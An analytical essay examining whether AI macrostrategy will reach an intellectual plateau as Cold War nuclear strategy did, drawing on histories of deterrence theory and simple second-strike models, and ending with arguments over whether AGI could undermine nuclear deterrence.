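# Why AI strategy may not settle as nuclear strategy did: structural differences and the evidence for them

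## What it would mean for AI strategy to settle as nuclear strategy did

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states should build, deploy, threaten to use and limit nuclear weapons. It began with the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Much of its theory came from civilians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded by the US Air Force. Most of them were mathematicians, physicists or economists (Betts 1997, *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*). AI macrostrategy is a younger and far smaller field. Its researchers study the largest questions about how governments and companies should develop and govern advanced AI, such as whether to race to build it, pause its development, share it or restrict it.

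Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that officials and experts regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work, to that of the bomb. They usually have weapons, races or treaties in mind, but one can also compare the two bodies of thought. Nuclear strategists wrote down most of their lasting ideas in roughly two decades after 1945. Many accounts hold that little of equal weight followed, though historians dispute both whether this is true and why. The plateau analogy is the inference that if thinking about AI follows the same course, its main ideas are already in place or soon will be.

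### The nuclear ideas

The golden age of nuclear strategy ran from about the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s, when most of the lasting concepts of deterrence were published. The dates vary by author, and *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* dates the golden age of academic security studies as a whole from 1945 to 1961. In an interview with Texas National Security Review, *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), the historian Gavin says the "big three" among the founders were probably Thomas Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter and Bernard Brodie.

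Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of a military establishment had been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). The means was deterrence, which prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from an attack and to suffer damage D if the victim retaliates, and puts the probability of effective retaliation at q. Deterrence holds when qD > G. Brodie's point was that the bomb had made D enormous.

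In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) argued that a defender has to count the weapons that would remain after a first strike, rather than try to match the enemy weapon for weapon. Many writers in the 1950s assumed that once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, neither could sanely attack. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined the Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and thought that a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate points in very strong shelters, he put the chance that any given one would survive at about one in a million. He called what was needed a capability to "strike second", later known as second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with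 unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy targets despite shelters and evacuation. The hurdles come one after another, so losses multiply. As an illustration, a force that kept half its strength at each of the five wartime hurdles would have about 3 percent left.

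In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the two superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology", which could produce a war that neither wanted. If each side can ruin the other even after suffering a first strike, neither gains by going first. Rivals therefore share an interest in protecting this condition, which strategists call mutual vulnerability. A defence against missiles can be dangerous because it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. Gavin writes that this thinking arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaties that limited missile defences and long-range missiles.

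Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which developed themes from his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), dealt with bargaining. No leader could credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy his own country, but he could take steps that raised the chance of such a war for both sides, and keep raising it until the opponent preferred to back down. Schelling called one version "the threat that leaves something to chance". Gavin finds this hard to reconcile with the arms control book, also in print by 1966, whose programme keeps the shared risk low instead of using it.

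### What AI macrostrategy asks

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future, and EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering it. Much of the work now concerns AI. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy work relevant to AI. Some of their questions are about as concrete as the ones Wohlstetter worked on.

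Writers disagree about whether a leading state should hurry towards AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Others expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, a proposed form of deterrence known as MAIM.

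A second question is whether a donor or a government should speed up any laboratories that have better values than others, or that take more care over alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. According to *We need holistic AI macrostrategy*, such help makes it more likely that a careful laboratory reaches AGI first, but it also intensifies the race and leaves less time to solve alignment. It is unclear whether the help does good on balance.

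Proposals also differ on who should build and control the most powerful AI systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history, and the proposals it describes include a government project like the Manhattan Project, a shared laboratory like the European physics centre CERN, and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs, especially chips, to states that don't join. These proposals are hard to combine, because a national project that guards its lead is a poor start for a shared laboratory.

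### Three senses of settling

A field can be said to settle when few new ideas appear in it, when its experts come to agree, or when people turn their attention elsewhere. People tend to confuse these three senses because each makes a subject look finished, but nuclear strategy shows that one can easily happen without the others.

Betts writes that for about a decade after the late 1960s, universities did little serious work on military affairs apart from arms control. He attributes this to the Vietnam War, which had poisoned the subject for academics, and to warmer relations with Moscow, which had made deterrence seem less urgent. Neither event answered an open question in the field. When the Cold War revived around 1980, attention returned, with new journals, fellowships and university posts, but on his account the basic concepts mostly did not change. He describes the debate of that period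 as "variations on old themes" and places the most novel research in empirical work, such as studies of what military planners had really been doing.

Whether scholars agree is a separate question. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) says that the most influential school of security studies largely considers the effect of nuclear weapons on international relations settled, but that academics as a whole have reached no consensus. Strategic stability, roughly a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, has been the field's organising concept for over sixty years, yet Gavin quotes the analyst James Acton as observing that its proponents never settled on one definition.

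Experts can also agree too early. By the 1980s, academics and civilian officials took certain theories of nuclear stability for granted. Researchers then examined the command and control systems leaders would have to use to give orders, and according to Betts, much of the theories' logic did not hold given the real limits of the equipment and procedures.

### The analogy in premises

Stated in full, the plateau analogy is a reconstruction, and no particular author answers for it.

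1. Nuclear strategists wrote down the main ideas of their field within about twenty years of 1945.
2. Few new basic ideas appeared afterwards, although weapons, governments and crises kept changing.
3. The reason was a general one: a powerful new technology raises a limited number of strategic questions, and able people find and answer most of them early.
4. Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in whatever respects made the supply of questions limited.
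5. Able people have given AI macrostrategy a comparable amount of work, or soon will have.
6. Therefore few basic ideas remain for AI macrostrategists to find, or few soon will.

The conclusion is about new ideas only. Someone who expects AI experts to agree, or expects the public to lose interest, needs other premises.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the nuclear questions ran out for a general reason. If new ideas stopped because of something peculiar to the Cold War, even an accurate nuclear record is no guide to AI. The premise about comparable work is also less certain than it looks, because it is unclear when to start counting. If the count starts with Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk, which 80,000 Hours lists as an influential early work, the twenty years end in 2033. But several studies in Hatz's review examine the years between the discovery of fission in 1938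 and the first bomb test in 1945 for lessons, when physicists could foresee the weapon but did not have it. If AI is still at that stage, the twenty years have not started.

The two fields may also do different amounts of work in the same number of years. By the 1960s, nuclear strategy had RAND and research centres at Princeton, Columbia, Ohio State, Harvard and MIT. A few dozen macrostrategists would need much longer to do the same amount of work, unless AI systems do a good part of it.

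### When a difference counts

Most differences between bombs and AI systems have no bearing on whether a field runs out of ideas. A difference limits the plateau analogy only if it involves a condition that helped nuclear strategy settle and that is missing in AI.

No nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so, as Betts notes, theorists had no messy historical record to complicate their abstractions, and a few simple ideas built on a small number of assumptions seemed very powerful. This lack of experience could well have helped the theory settle quickly, in which case it satisfies (a), but it does not obviously satisfy (b). 80,000 Hours warns that macrostrategists often theorise about AI systems and political dynamics that do not exist yet, and so have trouble checking their conclusions. The two fields are alike in this respect, which favours the analogy.

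For other differences, the doubt is about (a). Critics in Hatz's review observe that AI is digital and hard to detect. That is true and matters a great deal for verifying a treaty, but a critic of the plateau analogy would still have to show that the visibility of nuclear weapons helped the ideas to settle. The same doubt applies to the pace of technical change. An essay in VQR, apparently from 1969, points out that missiles with several independently aimed warheads, defences against missiles, and China's hydrogen bomb all came after strategists had built the basic theory. Since nuclear technology kept changing, a sceptic has to argue more narrowly that these changes left the theory's assumptions intact and that changes in AI will not.

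The test must also be applied separately to each sense of settling. Betts argues that academic interest in war rises and falls with the danger of war. If he is right, a drop in perceived danger helps to explain why interest in nuclear strategy faded, but not why later work produced so few basic concepts. A difference that passes both parts of the test removes only one reason to expect a plateau, and AI strategy might still reach one for another reason.

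People who doubt the analogy can point to five main differences:

- AI keeps changing quickly and on an uncertain path, whereas the destructive effect at the centre of deterrence theory was plain by the 1950s.
- Private companies build the leading AI systems; governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes.
- More than two parties compete over AI, and some of them are firms, while two superpowers dominated the Cold War.
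- Experts disagree about who or what would make AI dangerous, and nuclear strategists mostly had one catastrophe in view.
- AI systems can reason about strategy themselves, which no warhead could do.

### What a funder needs to know

Suppose a foundation can either fund another year of strategy research or spend the money acting on the best conclusions available now. Let p be the probability that the research changes its choice, B the value of choosing better as a result, c the cost of the research, and d the loss from acting a year later. The research is worth funding when pB > c + d.

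A real shortage of new ideas lowers p, and so favours acting. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence that p is low, as nuclear command and control shows. A loss of attention may even raise p, since there may be useful findings that no one has looked for. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument from the small number of researchers in the field. A funder who hears that AI strategy "has settled" should therefore ask whether new ideas are scarce, experts agree, or attention has moved elsewhere.

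Delay can mean missing the chance to act. Between 1944 and 1951, according to work by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz summarises, leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including plans to give an international organisation a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activities. The chance passed as the Cold War set in, and by 1955 nobody would have considered even a better plan.

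Acting on unsound ideas can also do harm. Gavin traces the gradual bombing of North Vietnam in part to Schelling's theory of coercion, which reached the Johnson administration through Schelling's friend John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. The bombing did not work as the theory implied it would. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue for strategy research and quote Bostrom on the value of analysis when people do not even know whether an action helps or harms. Supporting a careful AI laboratory is one such action. If a faster race does more harm than that laboratory finishing first does good, a larger grant does more damage.

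80,000 Hours also advises against relying on future AI tools to make the research easier, because AI progress is uneven. It recommends that some people work on the speculative questions now while most work on the risks that are already apparent. How many should work on the speculative questions depends largely on p.

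## What histories of nuclear strategy show about why its ideas settled

Over the nuclear age, weapons improved, arms companies paid for some of the theory, and more states built the bomb. People who doubt the plateau analogy tend to picture a simpler Cold War, in which the weapon stayed much the same, governments controlled it, and two powers faced each other. If the nuclear questions ran out because of those three conditions, AI strategy lacks something that nuclear strategy needed in order to settle. Because none of the conditions held throughout the nuclear age, we can look at what happened to the ideas when each one weakened.

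### What had settled by 1966

The main ideas came early. Brodie, in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, recalled that deterrence had appeared almost at once and was still the dominant concept. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, the standard history of the subject, say that the big issues of targeting, survival, deterrence and control took shape early in the nuclear age and still frame the debates. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate*, a May 1966 survey of the literature, describes a very wide range of competing viewpoints.

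Gavin quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found in *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966* (1989) a "basic tension" that affected all the key strategists. They accepted that all-out war was absurd once both superpowers had thermonuclear weapons that could survive an attack. They also became absorbed by the idea that threatening nuclear war could serve political purposes well beyond deterring a nuclear attack. Often the same people held both views at once, although the two plainly conflict.

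The conflict involves q, the probability of effective retaliation in the deterrence condition qD > G. An American president would almost certainly retaliate for the destruction of New York, but might not retaliate for the loss of West Berlin if doing so meant losing New York. So as the Soviet retaliatory force became less vulnerable to attack, q fell for an attack on an American ally, and Washington's threats became less politically useful.

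Schelling tried to get around this in a memo on the Berlin crisis, which President Kennedy read in July 1961. He advised planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which destroying a target mattered less than the message the explosion sent. Gavin takes this to include a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later called such exchanges a mug's game. He argued that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, then the first would use twelve, and sooner or later one side would decide to strike first in earnest.

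Betts describes how this tension troubled NATO. To keep the superpower balance stable, any nuclear first strike had to be suicidal and so unthinkable, but NATO relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons first to deter a conventional Soviet invasion. Betts judges that strategists never found a consistently rational solution. On this question, at least, they stopped producing new ideas because they were stuck, not because they had run out of questions, though the two look much alike from outside.

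The historian Benjamin Wilson, whose work Gavin draws on, found that early strategists meant different things by "stability", the field's central word, depending on their training. Jerome Wiesner took the idea from engineering and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, while Schelling took it from economics. Over time, and with little explanation, "stability" became "strategic stability", and strategists also began to use the term "crisis stability".

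The Berlin crisis, the most dangerous of the time by Gavin's account, is evidence against the view that these ideas lasted because they had worked in crises. It ended in 1963 with implicit political bargains, which Trachtenberg calls a "constructed peace". The United States undertook to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. At the time the United States had an overwhelming lead in strategic weapons, a condition that stability theorists regarded as unstable. Gavin says that nothing in Schelling's memo, or in the whole literature on stability, could have given Kennedy much guidance. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* adds that nuclear weapons may have caused the crisis, kept it from becoming a war and prevented its resolution, which makes it hard to count the episode as a success for any theory of nuclear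 weapons. Relations between the superpowers then soured in the 1970s, after they had signed the treaties that were supposed to secure stability, though Gavin does not claim that the treaties caused the decline.

### When the weapons changed

The strategists of the golden age thought their technology was changing. In early 1956 a RAND strategist told officers at the Naval War College and the Army War College that the speed of change was one thing that made nuclear weapons historically unique. Gunpowder came into military use in Europe in the early fourteenth century, but a hundred years later arrows still wounded Joan of Arc at Orléans and Paris, and accurate, rapid-firing guns took five and a half centuries to develop. The first nuclear test, by contrast, had taken place only eleven years before the strategist's talks. Doctrines were also changing quickly. The heyday of "massive retaliation",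 the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear attack, came little more than a year or two before that of "graduated deterrence", which allowed for limited wars.

Most of the lasting concepts date from these same years, so rapid technical change does not by itself keep a field from settling. This is a counterexample to the argument that AI strategy will stay open simply because AI changes fast. The same lecturer also observed that the physical changes had mostly been predictable from the start. Competent people had foreseen that bombs would become cheap, plentiful and more powerful, and that the Soviet Union would build them. A critic of the analogy can still argue that AI is different because nobody can foresee its course in this way.

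Later changes in the weapons offer a better test, because by then the theory was in place. During the 1960s the Soviet Union spent heavily on Galosh, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. American strategists responded with their existing argument that missile defences are destabilising, which Soviet officials found bizarre. Few American experts expected Galosh to work, so by their own logic it was hardly a threat. As Gavin points out, the United States might have done better to let the Soviet Union keep wasting money on it.

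The debate over defensive systems rested on a disagreement from the 1950s about whether mutual vulnerability was robust or fragile. If Wohlstetter was right that the requirements for deterrence were stringent, a defensive system could matter a good deal, but if two nuclear forces produced a stalemate automatically, elaborate treaties were hardly necessary. Strategists revived this disagreement when actual defensive systems arrived, without settling it or needing a new concept.

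Missiles with several independently aimed warheads changed the arithmetic of a first strike more sharply. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it owns. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200 and would have 800 left, so the incentive to strike first becomes much larger. But Wohlstetter had written about the same worry, that a first strike might leave the victim unable to retaliate, before these missiles existed.

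Accuracy and submarine tracking followed the same course. After the 1972 treaties, the United States bought a series of weapons suited to counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Gavin lists the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Historians whose work is collected in *Rethinking the Bomb* say the United States accepted equal numbers of weapons but kept seeking better ones, and spent enormous sums on finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. Soviet leaders came to doubt that they could keep a secure second-strike capability indefinitely.

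These purchases cast doubt on a central premise of stability theory, but the idea behind them was old. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that in 1962 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, declared that the main object in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces and spare its civilians. In that autumn's war plan, planners aimed only 18 percent of the weapons at cities and industry. McNamara soon retreated from the policy in public, but Betts reports that scholars who studied declassified documents found that planners had never abandoned counterforce targeting. In *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, MacKenzie cites an officer's notes on a briefing at Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, when General Curtis LeMay led it. The notes undermine many peace campaigners' belief that plans to "prevail" in a nuclear war were a recent departure.

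Official doctrine kept getting new names. Sandia National Laboratories' *US Strategic Nuclear Policy* lists "flexible strategic options" for 1969 to 1977 and "countervailing" for 1977 to 1981, but flexible response and counterforce already appear in its entry for the Kennedy and Johnson years. Freedman and Michaels see some accumulation of knowledge over the decades, but also a "marked cyclical character" in the debates. Rovner's *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* traces one recurring dispute, over whether nuclear weapons are usable in war. In 1946 Brodie argued that they were too destructive to be useful, and in 1955 President Eisenhower suggested using them "like a bullet or anything else". The dispute returned when the Trump administration proposed low-yield warheads for controlling escalation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rediscovering Debates on Nuclear Strategy, for the 21st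 Century* (2020) offered two articles from 1974 as a guide to renewed competition between great powers.

Reconnaissance satellites ought to have weakened the theory, but apparently did not. Strategists of the 1950s feared a massive attack without warning, with Pearl Harbor as their model. Satellites greatly reduced that danger just as Schelling and others were writing about it. Gavin adds that the fear rested on poor history, since Washington had known for months that its demands on Japan made war very likely. Stability still remained the field's organising concept. Part of the theory's durability therefore looks like habit, which would keep ideas in place whether or not the technology changed.

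All of this evidence calls for caution, because whether "no new concepts appeared" depends on whose concepts a historian counts. In *Casting the atomic canon*, Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021) examined the four editions of the history by Freedman and, later, Michaels. They found no mention of Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations and a severe critic of nuclear strategy. They also discuss nuclear winter, the prediction in the 1980s that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would disrupt the climate. This new finding about the weapons' effects seemed to call for a fundamental rethinking, but most strategists ignored it and the Reagan administration kept its policies. Egeland and colleagues point to recent scholarship that attributes this partly to deliberate information campaigns and to the way agencies funded research. On that account, the experts had stopped taking in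 new ideas, though the subject may still have had some to offer.

### Private money and official secrets

Although governments owned every nuclear weapon, arms manufacturers employed or funded some of the strategists who wrote about them. Egeland and colleagues trace where several well-known strategists got their money. Pierre Gallois, who argued that America's promise to defend its allies was not credible and that France needed its own bomb, was marketing director of Dassault, the main contractor for the first French nuclear bombers. Wohlstetter, who thought the American promise credible enough, worked for a think tank that got most of its money from the Pentagon. Martin-Marietta, then the leading manufacturer of American intercontinental missiles, funded the writing of two of Herman Kahn's best-known books, both of which treat nuclear war as something a country could fight. Egeland and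 colleagues claim that money influenced which arguments found publishers and audiences, but they do not accuse any of the strategists of dishonesty.

Private interests were thus involved on more than one side during the golden age, and the field still settled on a common vocabulary. This weakens the idea that state control kept the thinking orderly, but does not refute it, because all these companies sold to governments. None of them could decide to deploy a weapon, or race a rival company to build one on its own account. No private firm has had its own nuclear arsenal, so nuclear history offers no direct test of what happens to strategy when firms lead.

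State control may also have helped nuclear strategy settle through secrecy. Most of the people who wrote about deterrence had no access to war plans, and their theories could stay neat because they were seldom tested against the facts. The corrections that Betts describes, on targeting and on command and control, came only once declassification picked up in the 1970s. But if secrecy is what mattered, ideas could settle without state ownership. A company can also hide how it makes decisions, and strategists who study AI from public documents could settle on a neat theory for the same reason.

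### When more states had the bomb

Strategists such as Schelling expected their concepts to apply to other states and other times, but Gavin doubts that the concepts applied so widely. He writes that it is unclear whether states in regional rivalries, or in contests with several players, found ideas like stability relevant.

China is the clearest dated case. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and then lived for decades with two rivals that had far larger forces. By Wohlstetter's reasoning, such a small force invites attack, so China should have hurried to make its force safe. Gavin observes that China instead seemed relatively relaxed until quite recently. This could mean that the two-player idea did not carry over, but it also fits a concept that American theorists already had. *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes Kenneth Waltz, who held that "not much is required to deter" and that American estimates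 were absurdly high. On this reading, Chinese leaders took the side opposed to Wohlstetter's in an argument Americans were already having, and added no new idea to it.

West Germany, which never had a bomb, posed more problems for the theory. Its leaders were alarmed by a nuclear balance that reassured the Soviet Union, because they had reason to doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend West Germany. If West Germans lost confidence in American protection, they might build their own nuclear weapons, which could provoke a Soviet attack. To prevent this, the United States had to keep some nuclear advantage and plans for striking early, both of which stability theorists advised against. Gavin thinks this is why American leaders never fully accepted mutual vulnerability. The problem of reassuring West Germany does not appear in the most influential theory, because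 it modeled the situation as a game between two players.

Having more than two players also creates problems that two alone cannot have. A nuclear-armed state can drag a more powerful friend into its conflict, a danger Gavin takes from Vipin Narang's 2014 study of regional powers. Gallucci, Narang and Vaddi's *In Denial?* discusses how planners in Washington now have to deter Russia, China and North Korea at once. The last four chapters of Freedman and Michaels's 2019 edition are almost entirely new and deal mostly with the Middle East and Asia. Freedman and Michaels say that debates outside the superpowers have grown more important and more distinctive. They also maintain that the innovators in nuclear strategy have largely been American, and they leave open how far the newer nuclear states have innovated and how far they have faced the same old dilemmas.

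Of the three conditions, the bipolar structure therefore has the most evidence behind it, though the evidence is mixed. Additional parties created problems that the standard concepts handled badly, but did not bring on a second golden age. Some of the more distinctive later work is about those problems. Since the parties in AI include firms as well as states, this supports a modest expectation that theorists will find more to work on than a two-player theory would cover, though it gives little idea of how much more.

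### Other reasons why the ideas may have stopped

Historians offer several explanations for why nuclear strategy's ideas settled that do not depend on the number of players or the pace of change. The simplest is that the theory's logic was easy to exhaust because it needed few assumptions, and strategists had worked it out in detail by the 1960s. If this is the full explanation, later researchers should have found little to add, however many there were. The revival around 1980 came close to testing this. Researchers returned to the field, and they produced few new basic concepts, as the explanation predicts. In the preface to his 1989 edition, Freedman wrote of "the intellectual exhaustion of nuclear strategy".

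The Vietnam War is a weaker explanation. It helps to explain the empty decade after the late 1960s, but not why the recovery produced so few basic ideas. The timing also fits poorly, because Betts dates the shift of attention towards guerrilla war and the Third World to the period after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, before the war had discredited anyone.

The departure of talent is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Brodie left RAND in 1966, dismayed by what he called the "astonishing lack of political sense" among economists who had become eminent strategists. By the 1970s economists had almost vanished from the academic study of military affairs, and RAND had become something closer to a contract research bureau. Money was not short. The Ford Foundation set up arms control centres at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Cornell. Betts describes their work as often valuable but mostly technical,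 and as an extension of earlier ideas. When the field revived, it recruited largely through political science departments, and the new researchers did the work their training suited them for, comparing historical cases, reading archives and assessing conventional forces. The revival is therefore an imperfect test of whether the ideas had been exhausted, because few people of the kind who had produced the original concepts came back. A premise of the plateau analogy is that able people will already have found most of the ideas, but whether they have may depend a good deal on what kind of able people they are.

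Another explanation is that events never forced anyone to revise the theory. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian in McNamara's Pentagon, once told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Betts contrasts nuclear theory with counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrilla movements, whose theories were severely tested in Vietnam and, many observers concluded, failed. The same strategists worked on both subjects in the same decade, and they kept their nuclear ideas but lost credit for their ideas about counterinsurgency. If this is why nuclear theory lasted, AI strategy could settle while advanced AI remains hypothetical and become unsettled once there is experience to compare with the theory, even if the number of players and the ownership of the technology stay the same.

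Ideas about nuclear strategy probably settled mainly because strategists had exhausted a simple logic and their conclusions were never tested. Neither reason depends on the Cold War in particular, so both are general enough for the plateau analogy. But a plateau that results from the lack of a test lasts only until the first serious use.

### One case

All the nuclear evidence comes from a single field, which limits what anyone can infer from it. The 1950s are enough to refute the claim that fast technical change always keeps a field open, but one case is much weaker evidence of what caused the ideas to settle. Two dominant rivals, state ownership, a simple logic and the absence of nuclear war were all present together, and there is no second nuclear age, with one of them missing, to compare with the first.

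The nuclear case is even less useful for forecasting. If we treat it as one random draw from all technologies with large strategic consequences, and count it as a case where strategic thought settled within twenty years, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the fraction of such cases runs from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. Even that calculation is generous, because nuclear strategy is not a random draw, and people discuss it partly because it is the famous example.

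Studying changes within the case, such as those involving missile defence or China, solves only part of the problem, because those changes were not independent trials. Strategists in 1970 or 1985 had learned the concepts of the early 1960s as students, so they would have tended to see Galosh or the Pershing II in those terms even if the weapons raised new questions. The historical narrative has a similar weakness, because people who helped to build a theory are likely to remember it as nearly complete. *Rethinking the Bomb* argues that participants and security scholars without access to the main archives wrote much of the accepted story, and that academic historians left it largely unchallenged.

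Luck may also be part of why the ideas settled. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that since 1945 eight more states have built the bomb and the world has gone through innumerable crises without anyone using it. Deterrence may explain this, though Freedman and Michaels accept that the superpowers survived a number of close calls as much by luck as by good management. Egeland and colleagues quote a critic who suspects that if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, historians would now be explaining why that war was inevitable. The survivors would hardly have kept teaching the strategic ideas of 1962 unchanged. The historical record cannot show whether those ideas settled for good intellectual reasons or because the crisis ended without war.

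## What deterrence models assume and where AI departs from them

Simple models are useful where historical evidence is lacking. With a model, we can see which facts a conclusion depends on and how much those facts could change before the conclusion failed. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative and do not describe any real arsenal or AI project, except where they come from a named author.

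### Why the second-strike conclusion lasted

Suppose a state has N nuclear weapons, and each survives a surprise attack with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is (1 − s)^N. With 100 weapons and a 5 percent survival probability, that chance is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. On average five weapons survive, and the attacker almost certainly faces retaliation. The same formula explains Wohlstetter's alarm about ten bombers that each had one chance in a million of surviving, since the chance that even one would survive was about one in 100,000.

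The conclusion largely holds when the weapons change moderately. The chance that no weapons survive is close to e^(−Ns), so it depends mainly on Ns, the expected number of survivors. If more accurate enemy missiles halved s to 2.5 percent, the chance of losing every weapon would rise to about 8 percent. Doubling the force to 200 weapons would bring it back to 0.6 percent. A government that knows s even roughly can therefore restore its second-strike capability by building more weapons or protecting them better. This helps explain why multiple warheads and better guidance changed the size and design of nuclear forces but did not require a new concept.

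The assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a breakthrough in sensing has let the enemy find every weapon at once. The chance that none survives is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 10.5 percent. Even with 1,000 weapons, the figure is still 10 percent. If the state instead divides its 100 weapons equally between two kinds of force, and the enemy needs a separate breakthrough to expose each kind, the figure falls to about 2.9 percent. This is a reason to keep submarines, bombers and land-based missiles together.

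Deterrence holds when qD > G, where q is the probability of effective retaliation, D is the damage it would do, and G is what the attacker hopes to gain. It can still hold when the defender has a 10.5 percent chance of losing every weapon. If one surviving weapon is enough to retaliate, that chance lowers q only from 0.994 to 0.895, and D is so large that qD still easily exceeds G. But while the defender has to average over the cases with and without a breakthrough, an attacker that knows it has made the breakthrough can treat q as close to zero. The danger therefore depends largely on whether a government could ever be sure that it had found every weapon. If the damage from retaliation would be 100 times what it hoped to gain, it would need to be more than 99 percent sure.

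### Whether AI could expose the weapons

In a chapter for Perry World House's collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will probably not make any government confident enough to attempt a disarming first strike. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse against the real target. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, it would succeed only 37 percent of the time. AGI might improve the sensors and the planning, but Fearon cannot see how it could reliably estimate the chance of success without test data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani illustrates the political side of the problem by imagining someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's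 nuclear weapons are.

The defender also has many possible responses that do not require AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and choose attack routes by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of antisubmarine forces. Fearon also doubts that a perfect missile shield is possible and notes that states could get around one. If traffickers can bring huge volumes of drugs into a country, a government could probably smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

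If nuclear-armed states can still retaliate, winning the AGI race yields less power than many people expect. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma models how a temporary lead in AGI could turn into economic dominance. On Fearon's argument, even a state with such dominance could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

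The broad strategic picture of the 1960s would then stay in place, though Fearon does expect AGI to change security. He worries more about individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread distrust through a society. He sets aside some capabilities, such as mass mind control, because no one could plan a policy against an AI that can do anything. That is sensible for planning, but it means his conclusion covers only capabilities that people can now describe, and superintelligence may have others.

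The opposing case is partly about money. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent the victim from launching on warning
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale argues that all of these are physically possible, but that doing them all on the necessary scale has been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals still pay the old prices.

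Some of the hardware would undermine the independence assumption. Under certain conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites carrying lasers could find a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. The radar satellites could also locate mobile launchers on land. One system would then expose two kinds of force, so a mix of forces would protect the defender less than the 2.9 percent figure implies.

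Pimpale's figures on cost are less convincing. In the article's example, a missile costs $1 million, and defending against it becomes worthwhile once AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but the tenfold fall Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal. The article also cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and a further 21 to 22 percent on administration. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production and launch to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this reduction, because production involves a lot of engineering work and much of the price of components reflects design and testing.

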